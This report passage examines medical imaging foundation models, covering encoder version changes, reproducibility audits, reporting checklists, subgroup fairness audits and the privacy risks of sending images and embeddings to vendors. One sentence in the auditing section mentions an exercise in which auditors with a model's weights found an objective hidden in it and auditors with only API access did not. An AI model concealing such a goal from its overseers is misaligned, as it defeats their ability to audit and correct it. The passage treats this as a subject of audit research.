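Another method avoids fitting a matrix by describing each image by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference images, called anchors. A rotation doesn't affect these similarities, so this method would have solved the two-number example. Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, and with 1,024 anchors the heads kept only 86.6% of the AUC of a head trained on the new encoder's own similarities. They were also poor at telling left from right (0.572, where chance is 0.5). Anchors did better than fitting a new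 head only when the hospital had fewer than about 200 labels, so most clinics would do better with the linear mapping.

### Saved embeddings

A research group can protect a published result by saving the embeddings. Sellergren and colleagues did this with the 4,096-number embeddings of the Boston X-rays. They also recorded the version of the images (2.0.0), the version of the CXR Foundation service (1.0) and the identifier of the endpoint. Researchers who complete a training course and sign an agreement can download the embeddings and retrain any head built on them. The whole set is about 6 GB at 32-bit precision, which is small enough to store easily.

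Another team can use saved embeddings to check every step after the encoder, but not Google's preprocessing. It also can't add patients, because Google has closed the service that produced the embeddings.

A team with the Boston X-rays and the saved embeddings could run the X-rays through an encoder it can download, then fit a linear mapping from the new embeddings to the saved version 1.0 embeddings. Heads trained on version 1.0 could then score new patients without Google's service. Former users of CT Foundation could try the same with their own scans and saved embeddings, but many would have too few. If CT heads behaved like X-ray heads, a mapping fitted on 2,000 scans would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.75.

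To find similar cases, a search tool has to embed the new image with the same encoder that embedded the archive. The GDELT Project's *AI In Production* describes how a company that paid $10 million to embed its archive could have to pay again each time the vendor withdrew a model. GDELT, which monitors the world's news, runs its own embedding models for this reason. A hospital would pay much less, since embedding 500,000 images costs about $337. But doctors would see different similar cases after the switch, with no obvious way to tell which set to trust. In the convergence study, none of the 18 encoders did significantly better than chance at picking which of two X-rays a radiologist considered clinically closer to a third.

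### Encoders trained to stay compatible

The vendor can also prevent the problem during training. It keeps the old classifier head fixed and adds a penalty whenever that head does badly on the new embeddings:

loss = (loss on the new training task) + λ × (loss of the old head on the new embeddings)

The number λ sets how much compatibility matters. In the two-number example, the penalty would stop the new encoder from rotating the space, which would make the old head's answers wrong. But the new encoder then has to keep to the old one's layout, which may make it somewhat less accurate.

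However, the penalty protects only the directions that the vendor's own heads use, because the vendor doesn't have its customers' heads. A hospital's head for an unusual finding may depend on other directions.

A cheaper solution is for the vendor to publish a mapping between the old and new embeddings with each release, which it can compute because it has both encoders and plenty of images. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the matrix A has about a million entries and would fit in a 4 MB file. Microsoft doesn't describe either measure for MedImageInsight Premium, but customers could reasonably ask for the file.

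### An audit of a benchmark that used remote models

A remote model is only one possible source of problems in a study. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, re-examined his own pilot comparison of five families of report-writing models. He had planned 300 calls, sending 30 chest X-ray studies to each family with two different prompts. In July 2026 he compared the protocol with the code, the image files, the saved outputs, the statistics and the published archive, without calling any of the models again.

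Almost every stage had diverged from the plan:

- The 60 calls to Claude, Anthropic's model, carried the labels A and B, but because of a programming error all of them used a third prompt, C.
- Four X-rays reached the models with black and white reversed, because the software ignored the photometric tag.
- The 30 studies came from 28 patients, and at least one was not a frontal view.
- Only 297 reports had any text. The software had logged two empty files as successful.
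- The public archive still contained old model names and results after he had corrected the manuscript.

The statistics had a subtler error. Kozłowski's program deleted missing results from each column separately and then cut all the columns to the same length, so after the first gap it compared one patient's result with another's. Matching the rows properly changed the main test statistic from 154.73 to 182.29. He still withdrew the performance claims, because the program had failed to send a prompt and recalculation could not correct that.

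Users of embeddings could easily make the same mistake. If a program drops a failed image from the list of embeddings but not from the list of labels, every later label shifts by one patient. Storing each embedding with its image's identifier prevents this.

Kozłowski recommends a set of automatic checks that stop the work when something doesn't match. Researchers would store a checksum of the image exactly as the model receives it and of the prompt as the program sends it. For each call they would record the model they requested, the version the provider says it used, the settings, the time and the request number. They would reject model names such as "latest" unless the provider returns a fixed version. His release has 36 passing tests, but the checks on model identity are only a written specification. Nobody has tried the full set on a new project.

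The known faults were in Kozłowski's own software, and nearly all of them would also have affected downloaded models. He had not kept the exact model versions the providers used, so he couldn't tell whether any provider had changed a model during the study. The study is also a single small project that its own author audited, so it can't show how common such errors are. Still, the faults in his software show that version pinning would solve only part of the problem.

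### What reporting checklists cover

Medical journals use checklists to make authors disclose this kind of detail. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, set out 44 items that 72 experts helped to choose. Five of them matter most for a study built on someone else's encoder:

| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 9 | Preprocessing, including window settings, resizing and software versions |
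| 22 | The model in enough detail to rebuild it, with a reference for any proprietary model described before |
| 23 | Names and versions of the software used for training and for running the model |
| 24 | The source of the starting weights in transfer learning |
| 43 | Whether the software, model and data are available, and on what conditions |

No item deals specifically with remote models. Authors don't have to give the endpoint, the date of the calls or the version identifier the service returned. Under item 22 they can cite the vendor's paper on a proprietary model, even though the weights may have changed since the vendor wrote it. They can also answer "no" or "not applicable" with an explanation. Authors can therefore complete the checklist honestly for a study on a closed encoder even if nobody can rerun the study.

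Radiology guidance for language models is closer to what API users need. According to Kozłowski, it stresses exact prompts, sampling settings and model versions. An embedding model has no prompt or sampling, but authors who use one could still follow the rule about versions. They should also report the date range of their API calls and whether they saved the embeddings.

A checklist helps only if authors fill it in. *Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging*, a summary from the European Society of Radiology, covers 118 papers from before the 2024 update to the CLAIM checklist. Only 12 included a completed checklist, while in 70 the authors mentioned following it but offered no proof. When the reviewers checked the claims item by item, about 81% were valid on average.

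### Can Microsoft's customers pin a version?

Microsoft calls MedImageInsight Premium "continuously retrained" and lists "a continuously refreshed training checkpoint" (a saved state of the weights) among its benefits in the model catalogue. It doesn't say how often the weights change or whether a customer can stay on one checkpoint. Microsoft promises on its sales page that customers can move from the private preview to general release "with no code changes", but the same code can call a model whose weights have changed.

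The general rules of Foundry, the Azure platform that hosts Premium, are more encouraging. Microsoft lets customers start with a particular model version and stay on it. When they set up a standard deployment, they can choose to upgrade as soon as a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. If they refuse, the deployment stops working when Microsoft retires the version. However, the options vary by model and provider, and the rules don't mention the imaging models. Microsoft has made no clear public commitment to let Premium customers stay on one version, so a hospital should get that commitment in its contract.

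The vendor's commitment has to name the model version. Foundry numbers its model versions separately from its API versions, which define the format of requests and replies. Fixing the API version keeps the hospital's code working but doesn't fix the model's weights. The commitment should also cover preprocessing, which the hospital otherwise can't keep fixed.

In a Microsoft blog post, *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, Nagvekar (2026) advises customers with high-risk or regulated applications to upgrade manually and to certify each new version first. This is sensible but hard to do if the weights change continuously. Nagvekar also warns that an old and a new version may not be available in the same region at the same time, so a hospital that wants to fit a mapping should save embeddings from the old version while it still can.

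An unannounced update in the middle of a study could be worse than one between studies. Suppose a research group embeds images from its healthy patients in January and its diseased patients in March, and the vendor changes the weights in February. A classifier trained on those embeddings could separate the two groups almost perfectly by detecting which version of the model produced each one. Its AUC would be excellent, but it would be useless for diagnosing new patients. The group can avoid this by embedding all its images in one run, in random order, and saving the embeddings.

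Hospitals can at least detect a change by sending the same 100 public X-rays to the endpoint every day and comparing the embeddings with saved ones, allowing for small rounding differences. At Premium's list price, this costs about $25 a year. The check won't bring back the old weights, so the hospital also needs a plan to stop the tool when the check fails, refit the head on saved images and retest before switching it on again.

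Continuous retraining is a manageable nuisance for a research group that saves its embeddings, but a serious problem for a device maker. Unless Microsoft agrees to a fixed version, the open MedImageInsight is the safer choice for device makers.

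## What can outsiders audit through an endpoint?

A subgroup audit tests whether a model performs differently for patients grouped by sex, race, age, site or scanner. Hospitals and outside researchers can run one through an endpoint, as Ben Glocker's team did with CXR Foundation in 2023. Without the weights and training data, they will find it much harder to explain a performance gap and have fewer ways to close it.

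| What the auditor has | Measure a gap | Find its cause | Correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outputs, such as alerts | Yes, in error rates | Only by comparing kinds of image, such as X-rays with and without a tube | No |
| Embeddings | Yes, for any head the auditor trains | Partly, because the head and threshold are visible but the encoder isn't | In the head and the threshold |
| Weights | Yes | Better, because the auditor can study the encoder's inner layers | Also in the encoder |
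| Weights, training data and documentation | Yes | Best, because the auditor can look for missing groups and wrong labels | Also by retraining on other data |

At every level, the auditor needs well-labelled test images and a record of patient characteristics such as sex and age. Vendors that offer fine-tuning also let customers change a closed encoder without seeing it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) calls access to outputs alone "black-box" and access to a model's inner workings "white-box". It treats access to documentation, code and data separately, as "outside-the-box". A vendor could therefore keep its weights secret and still publish how many women were in the training set, or which scanners took the images.

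*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides direct evidence of how the system in use behaves. Auditors can also choose new test cases and use the same method on any kind of model. If the vendor continuously retrains the encoder, though, the results apply only to the version tested.

Customers who receive embeddings see more than users of a finished device, because they own the head and can read its score before the threshold turns it into a yes or no. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an audit of a model trained on US census data took an average of 2,349 queries with yes-or-no answers but 708 with raw scores. The reduction might differ for X-rays, but an auditor who sees only a device's alerts will probably need more patients than one who sees the scores.

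Some evidence also suggests that deeper access helps auditors find causes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective hidden in the model, while a team with only API access did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the data, it is unclear which mattered more.

### Glocker's audit of CXR Foundation

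In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues studied the first version of CXR Foundation, which Google then offered only through an API. They used 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients in CheXpert, a public Stanford collection. They kept 38,240 for testing and used the rest to train and select the heads.

The team trained three heads on the embeddings, one with a single layer and two with several hidden layers. They compared these with a DenseNet-121 that they had pretrained on photographs and then fine-tuned on the same CheXpert images. They tested all four models on pleural effusion, enlarged heart, pneumothorax and "no finding". They resampled the test set to correct for differences between the groups in size, age and how common each disease was.

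They first looked for signs of sex and race in the embeddings, using principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each X-ray has a position along each direction. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the positions of two groups:

D = maxₓ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|

F_A(x) is the share of group A's X-rays at position x or below, and F_B(x) is the same share for group B. D is 0 if the two groups are spread identically and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

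The team compared men with women, and each racial group with the other two, along the first three directions, which mainly captured disease. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference for CXR Foundation, compared with four for the DenseNet. The conclusion held when they kept only one X-ray per patient. The three directions accounted for 37% of the variation in CXR Foundation's embeddings and more than 53% in the DenseNet's, so CXR Foundation probably retained more information unrelated to disease.

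A significant difference can still be small. With 1,000 patients in each group, a D of about 0.06 is enough to pass an ordinary 5% test, before any correction for the number of comparisons. The team therefore also measured how well the models detected disease in each group. They set each model's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients and calculated Youden's J:

J = sensitivity − false-positive rate

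A perfect tool has a J of 1, and a tool that flags sick and healthy people equally often has a J of 0. A head that catches 80% of effusions and wrongly flags 20% of patients without one has a J of 0.60.

For "no finding", Youden's J was 6.8 to 7.8% lower for women than the average across all groups, depending on the head. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients. If J fell by 11% from 0.60 and the false-positive rate stayed at 20%, the head would miss about seven more of every 100 effusions. The DenseNet had smaller gaps between groups and performed better overall, especially on enlarged hearts. Glocker and colleagues concluded that CXR Foundation might be unsafe for clinical use.

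The researchers couldn't trace the cause because they knew too little about the training data. Google had reported that more than 700,000 of the roughly 800,000 training X-rays came from India, and the team thought this might have contributed to the racial gaps. They suggested that separating the possible causes might take controlled experiments that deliberately introduce one bias at a time. They also couldn't adjust the encoder because the API returned only embeddings, which ruled out many methods for reducing bias. In RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), Glocker said such models "need to be fully accessible and transparent".

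### Was the encoder to blame?

The audit is good evidence that these heads worked less well for some patients at Stanford, but weaker evidence that the encoder was at fault. The team studied one foundation model on one hospital's X-rays, and the comparison favoured the DenseNet because all its weights were adapted to those X-rays, while CXR Foundation's encoder stayed frozen. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that freezing may explain part of the gap, but measuring how much would have required fine-tuning the encoder. Google has since released the weights of version 2.0, so another team could now run that experiment, though on a later model.

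Youden's J also mixes two different problems. Suppose that scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that diseased patients score 2 points higher on average than healthy ones. The AUC is then 0.92 in both groups. Now suppose that everyone in the second group scores half a point higher than their counterparts in the first:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
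| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 37% |
| Youden's J | 0.68 | 0.59 |

J is 14% lower in the second group, although the model ranks patients equally well in both. A higher threshold for that group would remove the gap without changing the encoder. Glocker and colleagues found similar disparities in AUC, so a shift in scores can't fully explain their results.

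Encoding sex or race doesn't by itself harm anyone, as Glocker's own group pointed out in later work. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of head on Rad-DINO, a frozen Microsoft encoder, and tested them on eight findings. Heads that drew on the encoder's early layers encoded race most weakly but had the largest performance gaps. This study also used only one encoder and one hospital's data, but it shows that an auditor can't infer a performance gap from the encoding.

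Conventional networks also encode these attributes, so a hospital wouldn't avoid the issue by training its own model. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a logistic regression on a conventional network's embeddings predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77.

Other teams have compared embeddings with conventional models directly, and their findings disagree. *Embedding vs Image-Based AI* (Bahre, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on embeddings diagnosed disease at least as well as models trained on the X-rays themselves, and more fairly. An earlier version, *Fairness of AI Models in Vector Embedded Chest X-Ray Representations* (2024), suggested that weaker demographic signals in the embeddings might be the reason. Co-author Andrew Sellergren worked on CXR Foundation at Google. Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (2025) used 243,331 X-rays to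 compare a conventional network with heads on Rad-DINO and CXR Foundation, and reported that the foundation models failed to close the fairness gaps. A hospital can't settle this from the literature and should compare both approaches on its own patients.

### Gaps in ranking and gaps at the threshold

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on where race gaps arise, in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They trained logistic-regression heads on frozen embeddings from nine public encoders to detect 13 findings, which gave 117 chest X-ray models, each with a single threshold for all patients. A customer of an embedding endpoint would normally build a tool the same way, although this team ran the encoders on its own computers.

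| | Boston hospital | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race gap in false-positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false-positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

The gap is the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. A low false-positive rate often came with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays that lacked the finding, compared with 28% of White patients'. But it detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients.

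Lotfinia and colleagues then trained 22 more encoders to see whether pretraining caused the gaps. They tried balancing the training data by race and deleting words about race, sex and age from the radiology reports. Neither removed the gap in false-positive rates, and even an encoder with random weights had a gap of about nine percentage points. An auditor would probably have learned little about gaps of this kind from Google's training data.

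These results don't overturn Glocker's, because CXR Foundation was not among the encoders tested. A race gap in AUC of less than about 0.065 at Stanford could also have gone undetected. But the results suggest that a hospital should check its threshold first, which it can do without access to the model's weights.

With separate thresholds for each race, two patients with the same score could get different results because of their race, and many doctors and patients would object. Separate thresholds for each X-ray view are easier to defend, since portable X-rays of patients in bed look different from those of patients standing up. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work in which such view-based thresholds reduced a racial gap in missed disease, but they didn't test any threshold method themselves.

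Age is a harder problem because it also affects the ranking. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had a significant age gap in AUC. In an audit of embeddings from Rad-DINO, CheXagent and Google, Chavoshi (2025) also found that error rates varied most by age. A new threshold can't fix poor ranking, so a hospital with an age gap in AUC may need a better head or encoder.

### Google's answer

In *An intentional approach to managing bias in embedding models*, Weng, Sellergren and colleagues (2024), most of them Google researchers, argue that the finished model is what developers should evaluate and, where necessary, improve. Medical images carry signs of sex, age and race that neither people nor algorithms can easily pinpoint. Removing those signs from an embedding could make it look neutral while leaving the finished model biased or making it less accurate. They think an embedding should ideally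 contain as much information as the original image.

Harm should be measured in the decisions patients receive. Each decision comes from a particular head at a particular threshold, and a hospital can check it through an endpoint. Both Gupta's and Lotfinia's results support doubts about judging an encoder by whether it encodes race. Age can also be useful for diagnosis, so hiding it could reduce accuracy.

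Their answer is less satisfactory on what a hospital can do after the test. If it finds that the model ranks older patients inaccurately, it can collect more images or try another head, but it can't restore information the encoder has lost. Every customer also has to repeat the audit, and smaller ones may not have enough patients from each group. Google could run standard heads on each encoder once and publish the results by sex, age and race. Hospitals would still need a local test, but they would know what to look for.

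Glocker and colleagues agree with the other side that subgroup testing of finished models should become routine. The two sides differ mainly on whether the developer should also open the encoder.

### What newer audits needed

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models with both an image and a text encoder, including the open MedImageInsight. They scored each X-ray by comparing its embedding with those of two short phrases, one for a disease and one for no findings. They found clear gaps between age groups and smaller ones by sex and race. Results for Asian patients varied widely, probably because few of them had each disease.

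Simple classifiers could recover sex from MedImageInsight's embeddings with an AUC of 0.98, although plots of the principal components showed no pattern. An auditor who relied on such plots would have wrongly concluded that the embeddings contained no information about sex. Five of the six models were also better at detecting a pneumothorax when the X-ray showed a chest drain, the same shortcut the Emory team found in trained heads. All these tests used only embeddings, so outsiders could run them through any endpoint that returned embeddings for both images and text.

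Access to the weights matters more for correction, but doesn't guarantee it. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) fully fine-tuned several models on balanced data. GLoRIA became fairer, and the others less fair. Gupta and colleagues got their most accurate results from a head that combined information from four of Rad-DINO's layers. A customer can't build that head if the endpoint returns only the final embedding. It raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.79 to 0.86 but didn't consistently narrow the gaps between groups.

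Any endpoint customer can try a different head, which is sometimes enough to reduce bias. Sourget and colleagues cite a study of pneumonia detection with MedImageInsight in which linear heads were more biased than a nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels an X-ray according to the most similar ones in the training set.

The available comparison suggests that one chest X-ray model has larger gaps between demographic groups than doctors do, so it would not be an improvement in that respect. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared the model with three board-certified radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did for all three conditions tested.

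### What developers disclose

Google publishes where CXR Foundation's training images came from and how many patients they show. Indian patients account for 54% of the listed images but 83% of the listed patients, because an Illinois hospital contributed almost 13 images per patient. The model card doesn't break the patients down by sex, age or race, and it gives only overall accuracy. Google leaves subgroup tests to the developers who use the model.

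Google has said more about its skin model. Kiraly and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in its performance across skin types, but a test with few dark-skinned patients could miss a real difference.

Microsoft published results by sex and age for the open MedImageInsight, using the Wisconsin X-rays. For patients aged 41 to 60, the mean AUC was 91.0%, but the AUC for breathing tubes was 83.8%. The oldest group had just 99 patients for seven labels, or about 14 per label if evenly spread, too few to detect anything but a very large gap.

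Information about the training data can make an audit much more useful. Microsoft released the list of images it used to train Rad-DINO. Lotfinia and colleagues matched it against their own test set and found that 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-rays had been used to train the encoder. They repeated the main tests without Rad-DINO and another encoder with the same problem, and the race gaps in false-positive rates remained. The researchers couldn't have measured the overlap if Microsoft had kept the list private.

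Knowing what data a model was trained on can also suggest why its accuracy varies. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) found that a brain-scan model's accuracy varied with the make of scanner on two types of MRI scan. The model's developers knew that most of the training scans came from Siemens machines and suggested this as the likely reason. An outsider with access only to an endpoint could have measured the same gap but would have had to guess the cause.

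Few developers provide this much evidence. Of the 67 radiology models that Vergara-Richart and colleagues reviewed, developers trained 12 only on private data and tested just four across scanners. According to Digital Health's *Recommendations published to tackle bias in medical AI tech* (2024), the international group STANDING Together published recommendations in December 2024 to make health datasets represent the patients a tool will serve. Vendors could follow these recommendations without releasing any weights.

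Outsiders would still have to trust whatever a closed vendor disclosed. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) disregards everything a platform reports about itself and relies only on the answers that auditors collect. That is too strict for a hospital, which could put the vendor's statements into the contract, but the hospital still has good reason to test them where possible.

### Microsoft's "most auditable path"

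Microsoft says it designed its Premium models to be the "most auditable path" for customers who use imaging AI in regulated settings. This is plausible for security audits, because the endpoints inherit Azure's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications. For both, outside auditors check how a company protects its systems and data.

Neither certification covers whether the model misses more disease in women than in men. The open MedImageInsight is the better choice for that kind of audit. Sourget's team in France and the Emory team in Atlanta both reported weaknesses in it, and anyone with the weights can repeat their tests on the same version, examine the model's inner layers, or fine-tune it to see whether a gap closes.

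Outsiders have much less access to MedImageInsight Premium. Microsoft has opened the private preview to selected customers and software companies, so an independent researcher would probably need one of them as a partner. The closed encoder also keeps changing. The sales page doesn't break down Microsoft's own performance figures by sex, age or race. Microsoft mentions an internal responsible-AI review but doesn't publish the findings on that page.

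Premium customers can still run a useful audit of their own. Microsoft points them to a free evaluation tool and example notebooks, and they can fine-tune the model through the service. These options help customers measure a gap and perhaps reduce it, but do little to explain it. The claim would be stronger if Microsoft published subgroup results for every checkpoint and let independent researchers test each one.

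### A subgroup audit for a hospital

Suppose a hospital has trained a head to detect pneumothorax and wants to know whether it works equally well for all its patients. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the groups to compare, the threshold in use and the largest gap the hospital would accept.
2. Collect X-rays from consecutive patients who were not in the head's training set. Record each patient's sex, age and, where the hospital has it, race, along with the scanner, the X-ray view and any visible chest drain.
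3. Have radiologists label the X-rays without seeing the model's scores, and use a follow-up scan to settle doubtful cases where one exists.
4. Send all the images in one run, and save the embeddings with the model's version identifier.
5. Calculate the AUC, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate for each group at the threshold the clinic really uses.
6. Repeat the comparison within age bands and within each X-ray view, and separately for patients with and without a drain.

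The hospital then has to decide whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Lotfinia and colleagues measure the gap as

Δ = largest group value − smallest group value

Δ is almost always above zero, even when the model works equally well for everyone, because each group's value is only an estimate. To see how large a gap chance can produce, the hospital draws patients at random from its test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as it started with. It recalculates each group's value, subtracts the original value, and takes the largest result minus the smallest. It does all of this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these chance gaps are at least as large as Δ, then Δ is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A hospital that compares many groups should use a stricter cut-off.

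The draw must keep all of a patient's images together. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels so that no real gap existed. A test that treated every image as independent still detected a gap in false-positive rates 52% of the time, while the test that drew whole patients did so 5% of the time, the expected rate.

A hospital group should also analyse each site separately. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled data from their two hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUC, although none did within either hospital. One pooled model wrongly flagged 34% of Asian patients' X-rays and 11% of Hispanic patients'. Most of the Asian patients came from Stanford and all the Hispanic patients came from Boston, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of that gap.

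False-positive rates are the easiest to check, because most patients don't have the disease. About 200 disease-free patients in each of two groups would usually be enough to reveal a 12-point gap. Checking sensitivity takes far more labelling, as the earlier sample-size estimates showed, and a hospital with few patients from a minority group may have to pool results with other hospitals.

The hospital's next step depends on which numbers differ. If the AUCs are similar but the error rates aren't, it should look at the threshold, starting with differences between X-ray views. If the AUC is lower for one group, the hospital can add training images from that group or try another kind of head. If the gap appears only in patients without a drain, the hospital needs more untreated cases. After each change, it needs to test again on patients whose data it hasn't used before.

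Even a careful audit will miss some problems. The hospital can't compare groups it doesn't record, and many hospitals outside the United States don't record race. A tool might work well for women and for older patients but poorly for older women, and few test sets are large enough to show this. If radiologists overlook the same small pneumothoraces as the model, both will appear to be right unless a later scan reveals the mistake.

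Outsiders also can't tell from the audit whether a gap comes from the vendor's training data, its preprocessing or the encoder's design. A hospital that finds a serious gap in AUC and can't fix it with a new head has to ask the vendor for help or switch to another encoder.

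## What happens to patient data sent to a vendor

A hospital that uses a vendor-hosted endpoint sends patient images to another company for every test, audit and prediction. Removing names only partly protects patients, because the shape of a chest or a brain can identify someone. The added risk depends mainly on what the vendor keeps and whether the hospital already stores its records with the same company.

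### What leaves the hospital

If the hospital sends CXR Foundation a PNG or JPEG, it doesn't send the DICOM header. If it sends a link to a DICOM file, Google requires the header to include numbers that identify the study, the series and the image. None of the required tags contains a name, but the hospital can use its archive to trace those numbers to a patient. DICOM files normally also contain the patient's name and date of birth, unless the hospital has removed them.

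The access token that goes with a link creates another risk because anyone who obtains it can use it until it expires. A hospital should limit each token to the images it wants processed.

Converting an image file to another format doesn't remove text printed on the image. In 2017 Google cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication, after the US National Institutes of Health warned that they still contained personal information. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of how easily anonymisation goes wrong.

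| Kind of access | Pixels and any DICOM headers | Embeddings | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted endpoint | Go to the vendor | The vendor computes them and sends them back | The vendor keeps them |
| User-deployed endpoint | Go to the hospital's own cloud account | Stay in that account | The hospital controls most of them |
| Downloaded weights on a local server | Stay in the hospital | Stay in the hospital | Stay in the hospital |
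| Finished medical device | Depends on where the product runs | Usually stay inside the product | Depends on the manufacturer |

The vendor's logs can record when a hospital sent an image and from which account. Some systems also save the image or its embedding, so the hospital has to ask the vendor what it keeps. A hospital that uses the vendor's fine-tuning service also sends labels, which are often diagnoses.

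### Google's terms and Microsoft's terms

In its 2022 terms for CXR Foundation, one of its research endpoints, Google barred users from uploading protected health information under HIPAA or personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Google also banned using the service or its embeddings for patient care or to generate identifying information about anyone. The hospital had to de-identify the data and was responsible for any mistakes.

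Microsoft accepts identifiable data under its business associate agreement, so a US hospital can send images to the Premium endpoints without de-identifying them. Microsoft says it doesn't use customer data to train its models, which matters because it continuously retrains one of them. It also says protected health information stays inside the customer's tenant, the part of Azure set aside for that customer.

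Microsoft's sales page doesn't state how long the company keeps images, embeddings or logs, or which employees can open them. A hospital should get both answers in the contract, along with the region where the data is processed. Microsoft's terms are more useful for clinical work than Google's were, but they require the hospital to trust the vendor with much more.

### Matching X-rays without a name

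Packhäuser and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person. They used 112,120 images of 30,805 patients from a public collection. On 100,000 test pairs, half of them from the same patient, the network had an AUC of 0.994 and was right 95.55% of the time. Its AUC on X-rays from Stanford was 0.987. One version still recognised 86% of same-patient pairs taken twelve years apart. The network relied mostly on anatomy, especially the lungs and ribs.

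The network was 95.55% accurate on pairs of X-rays, but it wrongly matched 1.78% of pairs from different people. At that rate, comparing one X-ray with those of 30,000 strangers would produce about 530 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity works much better for identifying a patient. The top-ranked X-ray belonged to the right patient 99.6% of the time.

Retinal photographs are just as distinctive. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) describes a matching system built to find photographs filed under the wrong patient. The system ranked the correct identity first for 97.2% to 99.7% of images in three large studies from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. It also helped experts find mislabelled images in all three studies, so an ability that threatens privacy can also make records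 safer. Near-duplicate photographs can inflate such results, an objection critics raised to an earlier retinal study, so the paper includes tests with near-duplicates removed.

Other details in the file can also help identify a patient. *Anonymization of Whole Slide Images in Histopathology for Research and Education* warns that a pathology slide's scan date and the scanner's serial number, combined with the image, can allow re-identification even after the case number is removed. Head scans can show the outline of a face, and software that removes the face leaves the brain, which is also distinctive.

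A match reveals a patient's name only if the other image has the name attached, and few outsiders have such an image. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* similarly argues that success rates in studies matching brain scans to photographs of faces don't translate directly into real-world odds. The danger is greater when whoever is looking already has many medical images, as another hospital, an insurer or a vendor with many customers might.

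### What embeddings reveal

An embedding isn't anonymous just because it is much smaller than the image. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested five frozen encoders, none of them trained to recognise people, on two collections of repeated brain scans, OASIS-2 (150 people) and MIRIAD (69 people). It measured how often an embedding's closest match came from the same person, and how well a classifier could predict sex from the embedding.

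| Encoder | Same person, OASIS-2 | Same person, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Chance | 0.7% | 1.5% | 50% | 50% |

DINO-ViT was trained on everyday photographs, but its embeddings still linked most of the scans to the right person. AnatCL's embeddings were the best for linking scans and the worst for predicting sex, so a hospital that tests for one kind of leak can't assume it has ruled out the other. Shortening the embedding may not help much, since just 15 standard measurements of brain anatomy linked 75% of the OASIS-2 scans and 99.9% of the MIRIAD scans.

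These collections of brain scans are small, and MIRIAD is an easy test because it has many scans of each person, some only two weeks apart. But *Revealing Eye-dentity* (Seibel, Brügge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small classifier trained on the output of frozen encoders can re-identify people from retinal scans too.

The evidence for chest X-rays is weaker. In *Keyed Nonlinear Transform*, Lee and Kim (2026) used embeddings from a small encoder trained on everyday photographs to distinguish pairs of X-rays from the same patient from pairs from different patients. The AUC was 0.635, far below the 0.994 that Packhäuser and colleagues reached by training a network for the task. An encoder trained on chest X-rays or a more determined attack might reveal more. The earlier audits showed that chest X-ray embeddings do reveal sex and, less reliably, race.

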